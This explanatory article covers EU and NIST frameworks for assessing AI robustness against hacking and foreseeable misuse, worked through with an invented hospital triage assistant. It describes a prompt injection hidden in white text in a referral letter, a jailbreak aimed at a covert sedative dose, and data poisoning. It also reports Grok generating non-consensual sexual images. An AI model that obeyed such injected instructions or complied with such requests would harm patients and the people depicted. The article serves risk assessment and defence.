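# Protection against hacking and unintended uses as criteria in AI safety assessment

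## What the guidance asks, and what its terms mean

An AI safety assessment examines whether an AI system is safe enough for its owner's intended use. Two of its criteria concern people who behave in ways the designers did not plan for. They are whether the system is protected against hacking and whether its makers have considered uses they did not intend. In Europe, both criteria go back to the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The European Commission set up this group of 52 people from academia, industry and civil society in 2018. According to the Commission's official page for the document, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group presented the Guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a consultation on a first draft drew more than 500 comments. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements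 for it. Hacking and unintended uses fall under the second, "technical robustness and safety".

The Guidelines are non-binding advice, and they matter today mostly because lawmakers borrowed from them. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes them as the backbone of the idea of trustworthiness in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of AI systems. It cites Recital 165 of the Act, which encourages providers of high-risk systems to adopt further requirements from the Guidelines voluntarily. In the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system and places it on the market, and a deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority.

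### One paragraph, two demands

In a single paragraph on "resilience to attack and security", the Guidelines state that AI systems, like all software, need protection against weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, such as by hacking. An attacker may target the data, for instance by poisoning it; the model, for instance by getting it to leak; or the underlying software and hardware infrastructure. A successful attack can change the system's decisions or shut it down.

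Then the paragraph turns. For an AI system to count as secure, the group adds, its makers should also take into account unintended applications, dual use among them, and abuse by malicious actors, and should take steps to prevent and mitigate both. (A dual-use technology serves civilian and military ends or, more loosely, helpful and harmful ones.)

Unintended use is an odd thing to include in a definition of security, because a system that no outsider can break into may still do a great deal of damage in the hands of a customer who logs in with a valid password. Its pairing with hacking can be traced to section 2.7 of the EU's Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence of December 2018, which the group refers to in a footnote. Avin and Belfield quote the passage in full in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. It sets out three matters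 for study: what AI can do for the security sector, how to protect AI from attacks, and how to deal with the abuse of AI for malicious purposes. The last two are the Guidelines' two criteria.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI also merged two requirements in its final text. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had listed "Robustness" and "Safety" separately among ten requirements. Avin and Belfield, writing from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought the two worked best as separate requirements. They argued that nobody would call a bridge trustworthy unless it was both resilient to attack and safe for its users. An assessor who works from the final text has to separate the two again.

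### From the pilot list to ALTAI

The Guidelines ended with a pilot list of questions for people who build or use AI. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces the five on attack and security. The first four were about whether the organisation had assessed the forms of attack to which the system could be vulnerable, considered different kinds of vulnerability, put protective measures in place, and checked how the system behaves in unexpected situations. The fifth was about dual use and whether the organisation had taken preventive measures, such as not publishing the research or not deploying the system. A neighbouring set of questions covered general safety. PANELFIT's *Checklist*, which a European data protection project adapted from the pilot list, includes one on the safety risks of other foreseeable uses, "including accidental or malicious misuse", and whether there is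 a plan to manage them.

The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and involved more than 350 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Stakeholders could fill in an online survey or share good practice through the European AI Alliance, a Commission forum. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. On 17 July 2020 the group presented the revised list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, as a document and as a web tool that turns the answers into a chart and recommendations.

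| Matter | Pilot list, 2019 | ALTAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attack or vulnerability | Data pollution, physical infrastructure, cyber-attacks | Data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion |
| Protective measures | Integrity and resilience against potential attacks | Integrity, robustness and overall security, over the whole lifecycle |
| Testing | Behaviour in unexpected situations | Red-teaming or penetration testing |
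| Outside yardstick | None in the attack questions | Cybersecurity certification or compliance with security standards |
| Uses beyond the purpose | Dual use; foreseeable uses, including accidental or malicious misuse | Risk of malicious use, misuse or inappropriate use, and how critical the consequences would be |
| After release | None in the attack questions | Duration of security updates; a way to tell when a change merits a new review |

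Most of the changes help an assessor. Red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker, is something an organisation has either done or not done, while "unexpected situations" could mean nearly anything. The question about certification at least points to a yardstick outside the organisation, although in 2020 there was little to certify an AI system against. (The European standards bodies have since drafted a cybersecurity standard for AI, prEN 18282.)

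ALTAI no longer includes physical infrastructure among its examples, so readers who treat the examples as a complete list, as readers of checklists tend to, will examine the model and forget the server it runs on. The dual-use question was also dropped from the questions on robustness and safety, and nothing replaced it. ALTAI does cover malicious use as a risk to assess and grade, but that part of the list no longer includes the possibility that the system should not be deployed. This omission matters a good deal for a model that designs molecules, though hardly at all for a route planner.

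One of ALTAI's examples also needs correcting before anyone builds a test on it. The question on attacks describes model inversion as inferring the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. ALTAI's own glossary defines it as abusing access to a model to infer information about its training data, which matches current usage. Security researchers call the theft of parameters model extraction. In the 2015 paper that made the term "model inversion" familiar, which is on PANELFIT's reading list, Fredrikson and colleagues showed that a face-recognition model's confidence scores were enough to reconstruct recognisable faces of people in its training set. Both attacks breach confidentiality, but extraction takes the vendor's intellectual property, while inversion exposes the people whose records were used in training. An assessor who follows the question's wording could test for extraction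 and never check for inversion.

Two other frameworks cover similar ground. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, lists "secure and resilient" and "safe" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, which keeps the separation that Avin and Belfield wanted. NIST defines security as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access and use. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand unexpected events and recover from them, and extends this to unexpected or adversarial use of a model, including abuse and misuse. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk across a system's life. Under the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic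 Co-operation and Development (OECD), adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, a system should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety or security risk. Neither body specifies how much risk is acceptable, and NIST explicitly leaves that decision to the organisation.

### An invented hospital, and the terms applied to it

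A hypothetical example makes the terms easier to keep apart. A hospital has bought a triage assistant that runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to instructions. Patients write to the assistant through the hospital's website, describe what is wrong, and may attach documents such as a referral letter or a laboratory report. The assistant reads the message and attachments, judges how urgent the case is, drafts a reply, and can book an appointment directly in the hospital's calendar. The software company that designed the assistant is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. The intended purpose is the use for which the company designed and documented the product, in this case sorting non-emergency requests and booking outpatient visits.

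*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) gives the engineer's definition of safety as "absence of unacceptable risk", whatever the source of the risk. Security is narrower because it deals with opponents. An attack, or hacking in everyday speech, is a deliberate attempt to alter, steal, disable or gain unauthorised use of a system, its data or its infrastructure.

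The difference affects how far a test result can be relied on. Suppose the triage assistant misreads one referral letter in 10,000, and 200 letters arrive each day. In honest use it makes such a mistake about once every 50 days, and a nurse may well catch it. But someone who works out which wording causes the misreading can send that wording every day, and the assistant will fail every time. The figure of one in 10,000 was correct, but the low error rate gave no protection against this person, because it described letters from people who were not looking for the flaw.

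An unintended use is any use outside the intended purpose. Three kinds are worth keeping apart, because they call for different remedies:

- **Honest use outside the purpose.** A patient asks the assistant whether she can take two of her medicines together. She means no harm and may not know that the company never designed or tested the product for this.
- **Careless misuse.** A clerk in a hurry pastes in another patient's file to save typing, against the terms of use. He wants nothing worse than to go home on time.
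- **Malicious misuse.** Someone books dozens of slots under false names in order to sell them.

Clear labelling may be enough for the first patient, and training for the clerk, but neither will stop the person selling appointments. The AI Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for the unintended uses that a provider must anticipate. It covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, and it can include what all three of these people do. The legal term is therefore wider than the everyday word "misuse", which suggests that somebody has done something wrong.

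An attack can cause an unintended use even if no one steals a password or breaks into a server. For example, a stranger might send the assistant a referral letter with an instruction to cancel tomorrow's cardiology appointments, written in white type on a white background. The nurse can't see the instruction, but the model processes it with the rest of the letter and may carry it out. This is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a model's input, directly or inside a document it reads, to divert it from its intended use.

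Much misuse, however, needs no attack. A patient who has learned that "chest pain" moves people up the queue can falsely report it. He has an account, uses the form as the company designed it, and the software works correctly, so a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, would find nothing. If he instead coaxes the model into giving advice that its safeguards should block, such as how much of a sedative would go unnoticed in somebody's drink, he has used a jailbreak. A safeguard here is any technical or access measure meant to stop misuse. The jailbreak falls near the border between the two criteria because the person is a legitimate user but is also defeating a protection.

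The two criteria overlap, but each covers something the other does not. A hospital that shows its assistant is hard to hack has not shown that people will use it as intended. Listing unintended uses, however thoroughly, provides no evidence about whether the firewall is secure.

### Criterion, metric, acceptance criterion

Assessors use "criterion" loosely, which hides the main weakness of ALTAI. A criterion is a property that an assessor judges. For the triage assistant, one might be that instructions hidden in an attachment do not cause bookings. A metric is a quantity that measures the property. The usual metric here is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts under stated conditions that achieve the attacker's goal. If testers send 400 letters containing hidden instructions and 12 produce the booking those instructions ordered, the rate is 3%.

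To judge whether 3% is good enough, the hospital needs an acceptance criterion, which is a result fixed in advance that the test must show for the system to pass. The hospital might allow no more than two unauthorised bookings in 400 letters, with testers who know how the attachment filter works. At 3%, the assistant would fail, though it would pass if the limit were twenty. If the hospital picks the limit after seeing the result, it has not really tested the assistant.

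ALTAI supplies criteria but no standard for meeting them. An organisation can truthfully answer yes to the question about red-teaming after one afternoon of work or after six months of work by specialists. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does ask whether the organisation has defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use case, but it names no metric for resistance to attack or for misuse, and no level that would count as sufficient. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the complaint that ALTAI leaves businesses to assess themselves and lacks an assessment criterion, by which critics evidently meant a standard for judging the answers. *E-LENS* (2025) reports a related complaint, that ALTAI gives too few recommendations a company could act on.

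The expert group offered ALTAI as a prompt to "thoughtful reflection", not as a pass mark. ALTAI does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements, and it invites organisations to add or drop questions to suit their sector. The group's 2018 draft had already noted that a system recommending songs raises different sensitivities from one recommending critical medical treatment. A single threshold would make no sense for both, so a general list has good reason to omit numerical thresholds, but somebody has to set them for each particular system.

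Some papers partly specify what an adequate assessment needs. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, on AI tools for hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI and says that yes-or-no answers are not enough. It says the designer should justify each technical measure against the alternatives, on grounds that include security and misuse. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* lists evidence an assessor can examine for the robustness requirement, including an analysis of misuse cases, reports of red-team exercises and penetration tests, and fail-safe rules set in advance. For the triage assistant, this would be a real improvement on a ticked checklist, but if a red-team report recorded a 3% success rate, the assessor would still need the hospital's limit to judge whether that was acceptable.

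### What happened when people used ALTAI

Borg and colleagues, a group of eight from a research institute, a university and an engineering firm, applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when its radar and camera detect a pedestrian ahead. They were very well placed to do this because they knew the system closely. Two of them drafted the assessment, two refined it from an ethical perspective, and four checked it from an industrial one. They judged every question under technical robustness and safety to be relevant, but found the questions "generally very broad", with the developer left to argue that its measures are sufficient. Developers do the same in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Car makers have decades of practice with safety cases and detailed standards to follow, and Borg and colleagues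 wanted ALTAI to refer to such standards explicitly. They also suggested splitting the requirement in two, one part for accuracy and robustness and the other for safety and security. They assessed only one prototype and were friendly to it, but their complaint about breadth carries, if anything, more weight because they knew the system so well.

Developers may also not consider these questions very important. Saad and colleagues asked the ten developers and data scientists of AI-PROGNOSIS, a European project that predicts the risk and course of Parkinson's disease, how important each ALTAI topic was to their work. Accuracy, privacy and reliability were in the top group, with averages between 7.1 and 8.4 out of 10. Resilience to attack was in the next group, between 6.0 and 6.8, and general safety, which includes misuse in ALTAI, was lower, between 5.0 and 5.8. The survey had three answers,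 worth one, two and three points, and Saad and colleagues multiplied the averages by 10/3. This makes low ratings look higher than they were, since a relevant topic could not score below 3.3. On the original scale, resilience to attack was about "medium" and general safety was between "low" and "medium". Ten people on one project cannot represent clinical AI in general, as Saad and colleagues stress, but these ratings are still a little uncomfortable to see in a medical project.

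A self-assessment can also lead to few changes. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports how the developers of AgeX, software that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays, scored their own system with ALTAI. The lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. The developers added a disclaimer about human autonomy, discussed the environmental footprint, and concluded that the other requirements, including technical robustness, called for no changes. That may be true, but a questionnaire score is weak evidence for it, since the same people built the system, answered the questions and interpreted the result.

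Partners in SHAPES, a group of health-care pilots, were happier with the tool and found it reliable and easy to use, according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*. Stahl and Leach (2023), who tried it on brain research in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, were more guarded. They expect such assessments to work best in combination with other approaches.

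One can check whether an assessment is "reliable" by having several people assess the same system separately. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud did this in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, published in September 2026, with a product recommender on a Norwegian website for second-hand goods. The three researchers, whose fields were human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, first practised on one requirement and compared notes. Each then completed the whole list alone, and two senior employees of the company completed it together. The transparency scores ranged from zero, given by one of the researchers, to about 4, given by the company. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the charts are useful for discussion but should not be read as objective measurements. Four assessments of one recommender are a small sample, but they are enough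 to show that the score can depend heavily on who fills in the form.

The assessors agreed more closely on technical robustness and safety, where all four gave low marks. Those marks may reflect an insecure recommender or only missing information, and the chart does not distinguish between the two. The researchers had seen no security test results and no description of the architecture, and the company could not answer several questions about the internals because it had bought the component off the shelf. The tool's advice did not help much. One recommendation was to put in place measures to ensure the system's integrity, robustness and overall security against potential attacks, which just restates the ALTAI question as an instruction. When asked how useful the exercise had been for evaluating the recommender, the company answered "Very little useful" and explained that the questions seemed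 meant for firms that develop their own algorithms.

The invented hospital is in the same position as that company. It did not train the language model inside its triage assistant, and it may not know what data went into the model or how the software company tested it. The hospital can test the finished product with hidden instructions itself. To check for poisoned training data, or for what the model might reveal about the people in that data, it needs documents that the provider must be willing to share, and it should ask for them before signing the contract.

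## Listing the unintended uses a system must account for

Before anyone can test the triage assistant, someone has to decide which uses to test. Patients can type anything into it. One will ask for help with a wedding speech, another will describe a heart attack, and eventually someone will ask about sedatives for a harmful purpose. Assessors can't try every possible message, so they need a list of uses that a few people can work through in a few weeks, and a reason for leaving out the rest.

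### What a provider has to foresee

Two definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act help identify which uses are unintended. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated copy of the Act, gives both in their current form. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and any promotional or sales material. If the manual limits the assistant to non-emergency requests but the brochure promises "help with any health worry, day or night", the brochure also counts towards the intended purpose.

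Reasonably foreseeable misuse is predictable use of a system outside its intended purpose. It can also arise from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a patient tells the assistant on her phone to get her the earliest appointment it can, and it books three slots to be safe. Two other patients lose their places, even though nobody has behaved badly.

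The definition covers uses that a provider could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not it did, but not every use a person could imagine. The Act gives no probability above which a use becomes foreseeable, so the assessor has to argue from evidence. Good evidence would be that people already use a similar product this way, or that the hospital's phone receptionists hear the same request every week. Without such evidence, an obvious motive and an easy method are usually enough.

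Article 9 sets out how providers of high-risk systems must apply these definitions. They must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, then estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge both in that use and under foreseeable misuse. Broadly, a system is high-risk if it belongs to one of the Act's listed areas of use, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The triage assistant is invented and lacks the details needed to tell whether it qualifies, but the method is worth following either way.

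The provider probably has to act on the risks of misuse as well as study them, even though the next instruction, to adopt measures against the risks, refers back only to the risks of the intended use. Paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, which includes misuse, and to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable.

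Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design and development, or by supplying adequate technical information. The company cannot reasonably prevent a patient from printing the assistant's reply and altering it to get a week off work, so an assessor can leave that use off the list.

### What the draft standard adds

The Act does not specify a method, and the European standards bodies are now drafting one in prEN 18228, a standard on AI risk management. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafting committee finalised its text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The formal enquiry opened in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. In Germany, the public can comment until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*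 (2026). The wording can still change, though perhaps not by much. Under the fast track described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard that passes its enquiry skips the formal vote, and the comments are held over for the next version.

The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), repeats the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse and adds two notes. Under the first, foreseeable behaviour includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users. Under the second, misuse can be intentional or unintentional, so a company can't remove the person selling appointments from its list just because it regards criminals as a matter for the police.

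Other definitions in the draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces, widen the list further. Harm includes interference with a fundamental right, even if the person suffers no detriment and never finds out. Under this definition, the clerk who pastes in another patient's file causes harm as soon as he does so. Providers are also to identify vulnerable groups by looking at foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. A temporary change in health can put someone in such a group, and most people writing in to a hospital have had one. A cyber threat can itself be a hazard, so hacking and misuse can share one set of records even though they need different tests.

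The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, like ALTAI, does not specify how much risk is too much. It is written for providers, though a hospital that only deploys a system can also use its method.

### Working from hazards

Under the draft, the provider first states the system's intended purpose and lists its foreseeable misuse. The provider then identifies the characteristics of the system that affect risk, followed by the hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone. After that, the provider estimates, evaluates and controls the risks. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, follows much the same sequence, and the European committee took some of its vocabulary from that standard.

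The central idea is to separate a hazard from the harm it may cause. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an assistant that answers every message in the same calm tone. It causes no harm until someone is exposed to it. If a patient writes about tightness in her chest and the assistant offers her an appointment on Thursday, she is in a hazardous situation, because she is at home and untreated, and she believes the hospital has dealt with her. The possible harm is damage to her heart.

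Splitting the chain like this lets an assessor put a rough number on each link. Suppose the assistant receives 200 messages a day, or 73,000 a year, and one in 1,000 comes from someone having an emergency, which makes 73 people a year. If the assistant offers a routine appointment to one in ten of them, about seven people a year stay at home when they shouldn't. If one in seven of those comes to lasting harm, the hospital should expect about one such case a year. All these figures are invented, and a real assessor probably wouldn't know any of them to within a factor of three. Even so, the assessor can use the breakdown to identify which links can be changed. The software company can do a lot to reduce the one-in-ten error rate, but the hospital has little control over how many frightened people write to it at night.

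A device can also be dangerous when nothing in it has failed. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". A lane-keeping system may work exactly as designed and still kill a driver who, after an hour of faultless steering, has started to read his phone. Under the standard, manufacturers have to address this kind of foreseeable misuse. Engineers also sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown. For the triage assistant, the equivalent of this driver is a nurse who has approved 500 sensible drafts in a row and no longer reads them. Hazard analysis is good at finding cases like hers but weaker at anticipating people who set out to do damage, because it starts from the product rather than from their goals.

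### Working from people who mean harm

The US standards institute NIST starts with the people who might misuse a system. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) gives voluntary guidance to developers of large general-purpose models whose misuse could threaten public safety. The document appears to have remained a draft. NIST published this second public draft in January 2025 and closed the consultation on 15 March 2025, which is the last step in the timeline of Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

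NIST's basic tool is the threat profile. For each misuse, the developer writes down who might attempt it, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, how much the model would help with each task, and the harm that would result. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a foreign government would use it differently. The developer then estimates likelihood and impact, taking into account the person's motives and resources, and compares the result with what the same person could already do without the model. NIST calls the difference the marginal risk.

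The profile of the person who sells appointments might describe someone who wants money and needs no technical skill. He has to collect names and dates of birth, invent plausible complaints, book the slots, find buyers, and get the buyers seen under names that aren't theirs. The assistant helps only with the complaints and the bookings. The harm is that sick people wait longer. He could already do this by telephone, so the extra risk comes mostly from scale. Each call takes several minutes and a receptionist may recognise his voice, whereas a simple script could send the assistant 50 messages in a morning.

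Writing out the chain of misuse also reveals remedies that don't involve AI. If the front desk checks identity cards, the seller's customers can't use what they bought and his business fails. NIST points out more generally that the model is only one element of misuse risk, and that existing controls elsewhere in the chain may matter more.

NIST wrote this guidance with biological weapons and cyber-attacks in mind, and it covers only deliberate misuse. Used alone, it would miss the patient with chest pain, who is a far more pressing problem for a hospital than any criminal, so an assessor needs both methods. NIST also suggests recording how the developer chose the profiles and why it judged them sufficient, and this advice applies to both methods.

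### Can it, how well, and does anyone

A list made this way will contain some uses that the system can't perform and others that nobody would bother with. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers three criteria for sorting them. Plausibility is whether the system can perform a malicious use even once. Performance is how well it does so, in quality, reliability and cost, compared with other methods, including a person working unaided. Observed use is whether people use the system this way in practice.

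Somebody first has to choose the Ys, the unintended uses to assess, and Goldstein and Sastry admit that the possibilities are "almost endless". They suggest asking experts in different fields, studying past incidents with related technologies, consulting published taxonomies of risk, reviewing policymakers' concerns, and using threat modelling to find a system's weak points. For the hospital, the first two methods would probably yield the most. A pharmacist and an experienced receptionist could list a page of unintended uses in an afternoon.

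Each stage requires different evidence. Testers can establish that a use is plausible by trying it, without a full demonstration. If the assistant will explain the safe dose of a sedative, they can treat it as plausible that it would also explain an unsafe one. Measuring performance requires benchmarks or experiments with people. If the assistant's answer about sedatives is vaguer than the package leaflet, a poisoner has little reason to prefer it, and the use moves down the list. Evidence of actual use comes from monitoring, journalists' investigations and incident databases.

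Assessors can miss unintended uses at every stage. Testers who fail to get a system to do something may only have failed to find the right prompt, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. Monitoring is likely to undercount misuse, because people who misuse a system tend to hide it.

A use can be missing from accurate logs and still occur later. Suppose the hospital runs a pilot and reads 3,000 messages without finding one question about combining medicines. If the true share of such questions is p, the chance of seeing none in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The pilot's result is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a rate of one in 1,000, or one question every five days at 200 messages a day. This calculation assumes that the pilot's patients resemble later ones and that the person reading the messages recognises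 such questions. Logs are therefore much more useful for adding uses to the list than for removing them, and a use that could cause severe harm should stay on the list even if nobody has tried it yet.

### When the purpose has no boundary

A serious objection to listing unintended uses is that a large language model has no particular purpose, so its unintended uses have no natural limit and any finite list is arbitrary. NIST puts this problem first among the challenges it lists, because a model trained on broad data can be used in fields its developer never considered, which makes misuse hard to anticipate, measure or monitor.

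One reply is to rank uses by the severity of the harm they could cause. There are endless possible uses but far fewer kinds of harm, so an assessor can start from the harms and work back to the uses that could lead to them. With the triage assistant, people can be injured by its advice or by a delay in treatment, lose their privacy, or lose their place in the queue. Most uses, such as writing wedding speeches, lead to none of these harms and can be dropped at once. The weakness of this method is that it misses any harm the assessors don't think of.

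Another reply is to give the deployer part of the work. The hospital knows things the model's developer doesn't, such as that half of its messages arrive after the clinics close. NIST expects deployers to manage the risks specific to their deployment, starting from the developer's information. But it warns that a product can inherit misuse risks from the underlying model, which the hospital can't inspect. The AI Act places the Article 9 duty on the provider in any case. Sharing the work is sensible as long as the developer also gives the hospital the information it needs to do its part.

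The most effective response, for a product like this one, is to limit what people can access. If the software company removes the assistant's ability to cancel appointments, every misuse that depends on cancelling disappears, including the ones nobody had imagined. Requiring patients to log in has a similar effect on misuses that depend on false names. Both measures have drawbacks. For example, some of the people who most need a doctor will never manage to set up an account.

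These answers to the objection work better for the product than for the model. The assistant can only set a level of urgency, send a reply and make a booking, so an assessor can go through those actions one by one and ask who would want each to go wrong. But the text of the assistant's replies is open-ended. To control it, the hospital depends on safeguards that determined users may get around, and only testing can show how well those safeguards work.

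### "Not intended for"

A provider can shorten the list more quickly by excluding unwelcome uses in its terms and conditions. A statement such as "This service is not intended for emergencies" is easy to add, and the provider may sincerely believe that it settles the matter, but people may still use the service in an emergency.

Under the Act, the sentence puts emergencies outside the intended purpose, but they remain foreseeable, and the provider still has to evaluate their risks. Article 9 also sets an order of preference for the remedies. The provider must first reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then apply controls to the risks that design can't remove, and then give deployers information, including warnings, and, where appropriate, training.

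A warning accounts for an unintended use when the person reads it at the moment it matters, is willing to follow it, and has an alternative to the system. If the assistant recognises the words "chest pain", stops, and displays the emergency number with a button to call it, most patients will press the button. Almost nobody will read the same warning if it appears only in paragraph 14 of the terms.

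A fair test of the sentence is whether anyone expects it to reduce the number of people harmed. If no one does, it only decides who gets the blame, in this case a frightened patient who didn't read the terms. The hospital can do this too, by telling the software company that it understands the product's limits and then putting a large button on its home page that reads "Worried? Ask us now".

### Six unintended uses of the triage assistant

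Suppose the software company's engineers and the hospital's nurses list unintended uses separately. The engineers find 20 and the nurses 18, with 12 on both lists, so together they have found 26 different uses. A method ecologists use to count fish can roughly estimate how many they missed. If the two groups searched independently, the total is about 20 × 18 ÷ 12, or 30, which leaves four that neither group found. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to think of the obvious uses and overlook the same strange ones. If the lists had shared only three entries, the estimate would have been 120, and it would have been far too early to stop searching.

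The assessor shortens the list of 26 entries by merging those that lead to the same harm and need the same remedy. For instance, one entry can cover the phone assistant that books three slots and the person who sells appointments, because a cap on bookings stops both. Six of the remaining entries show the range of unintended uses.

The hospital sets its scales and its rule before rating any use. It rates likelihood by how often someone attempts the use. Frequent means at least weekly, rare means less than once a year, and occasional means anything in between. It rates severity by the worst harm that could plausibly follow. Minor means inconvenience, serious means delayed care or a breach of privacy, and critical means lasting injury or death. A use needs a safeguard if it is critical, however rare, or if it is both serious and frequent. For all other uses, training, labelling or ordinary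 supervision is enough.

| Unintended use | Likelihood | Severity | Safeguard needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient describes an emergency instead of calling for help | Frequent | Critical | Yes: stop, show the emergency number, alert a nurse |
| A patient asks whether she can combine two medicines | Frequent | Critical | Yes: decline and pass the question to a pharmacist |
| A clerk pastes in another patient's file | Occasional | Serious | No: train staff and check a sample of the logs |
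| Someone books dozens of slots under false names to sell them | Frequent once it starts | Serious | Yes: cap bookings per person, check identity at the desk |
| A patient invents chest pain to move up the queue | Frequent | Minor | No: a nurse reviews urgent cases |
| A user coaxes out the dose of a sedative that would go unnoticed in a drink | Rare | Critical | Yes: refuse, and test whether the refusal holds |

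The rule avoids the common shortcut of scoring both scales from one to three and multiplying the scores. Multiplying would give the sedative question (one times three) the same score as the invented chest pain (three times one), although the first could lead to a death and the second would mostly inconvenience nurses.

Some of the results are less obvious than they look in the table. The patient with the two medicines needs more than a clear label, although a label seemed as if it might be enough before the severity was rated. A wrong answer could injure her, and a label does not protect her if the assistant answers anyway.

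The system has no technical safeguard against patients who invent chest pain to jump the queue, because a filter that discounted reports of chest pain would sometimes discount those of patients having a heart attack. The hospital does better to accept some queue-jumping and let a nurse judge who needs urgent care.

Two people should rate the list separately, because the assessors of the Norwegian recommender differed widely when each completed ALTAI alone. Both should rate each use as if no safeguard existed. Otherwise, a rater may mark the sedative question as harmless because the model "already refuses that", and the testers will not check the refusal that most needs testing.

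## The European ban on sexual deepfake systems as a test of foreseeable use

A provider that overlooks an unintended use has usually done a poor risk assessment. Since 2 December 2026, overlooking one kind of use can also make it illegal to sell the system in the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change by adding two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent, and point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

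Article 5 applies to every AI system, so the provider of a photo editor now has to consider its misuse for sexual deepfakes even if the editor never counts as high-risk. The duty in Article 9 to assess foreseeable misuse applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest.

The hypothetical triage assistant only writes text, so neither ban affects it. If the software company added a scar preview, a patient could upload a photograph of her knee, type what operation she is having, and get back a picture of how the knee should look a year later. But someone else could upload a photograph of a clothed colleague and type an instruction to undress her. The company would not have intended this use, but whether it could legally keep selling the assistant would depend on what it had done about it.

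### From Grok to a ban

"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, first became popular in 2017, according to Euronews (2026), which puts worldwide downloads of deepfake pornography apps at more than 705 million. The scandal that preceded the ban, however, involved a general-purpose product, the chatbot Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI. Early in 2026, Grok was generating nude images of people without their consent. Euronews writes that it produced "millions" of sexually explicit images of women and children.

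Euronews does not explain how that figure was reached. It also doesn't report how many such requests Grok refused, so the figure can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The events are still useful to an assessor, because even a much smaller number would show that ordinary users of a mass-market chatbot will make such requests and that the chatbot may comply.

In January 2026, the European Commission began investigating X, the social network that includes Grok. It acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that this law can only compel platforms and search engines to run their own services properly. It therefore applies to Grok inside X, but not to a nudification app that people download separately.

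The European Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a negotiating position on the whole Omnibus that included a ban, as heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps* reports. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, which the European Commission announced in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The final regulation is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July, and providers had until 2 December to make their systems comply.

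### What output the ban covers

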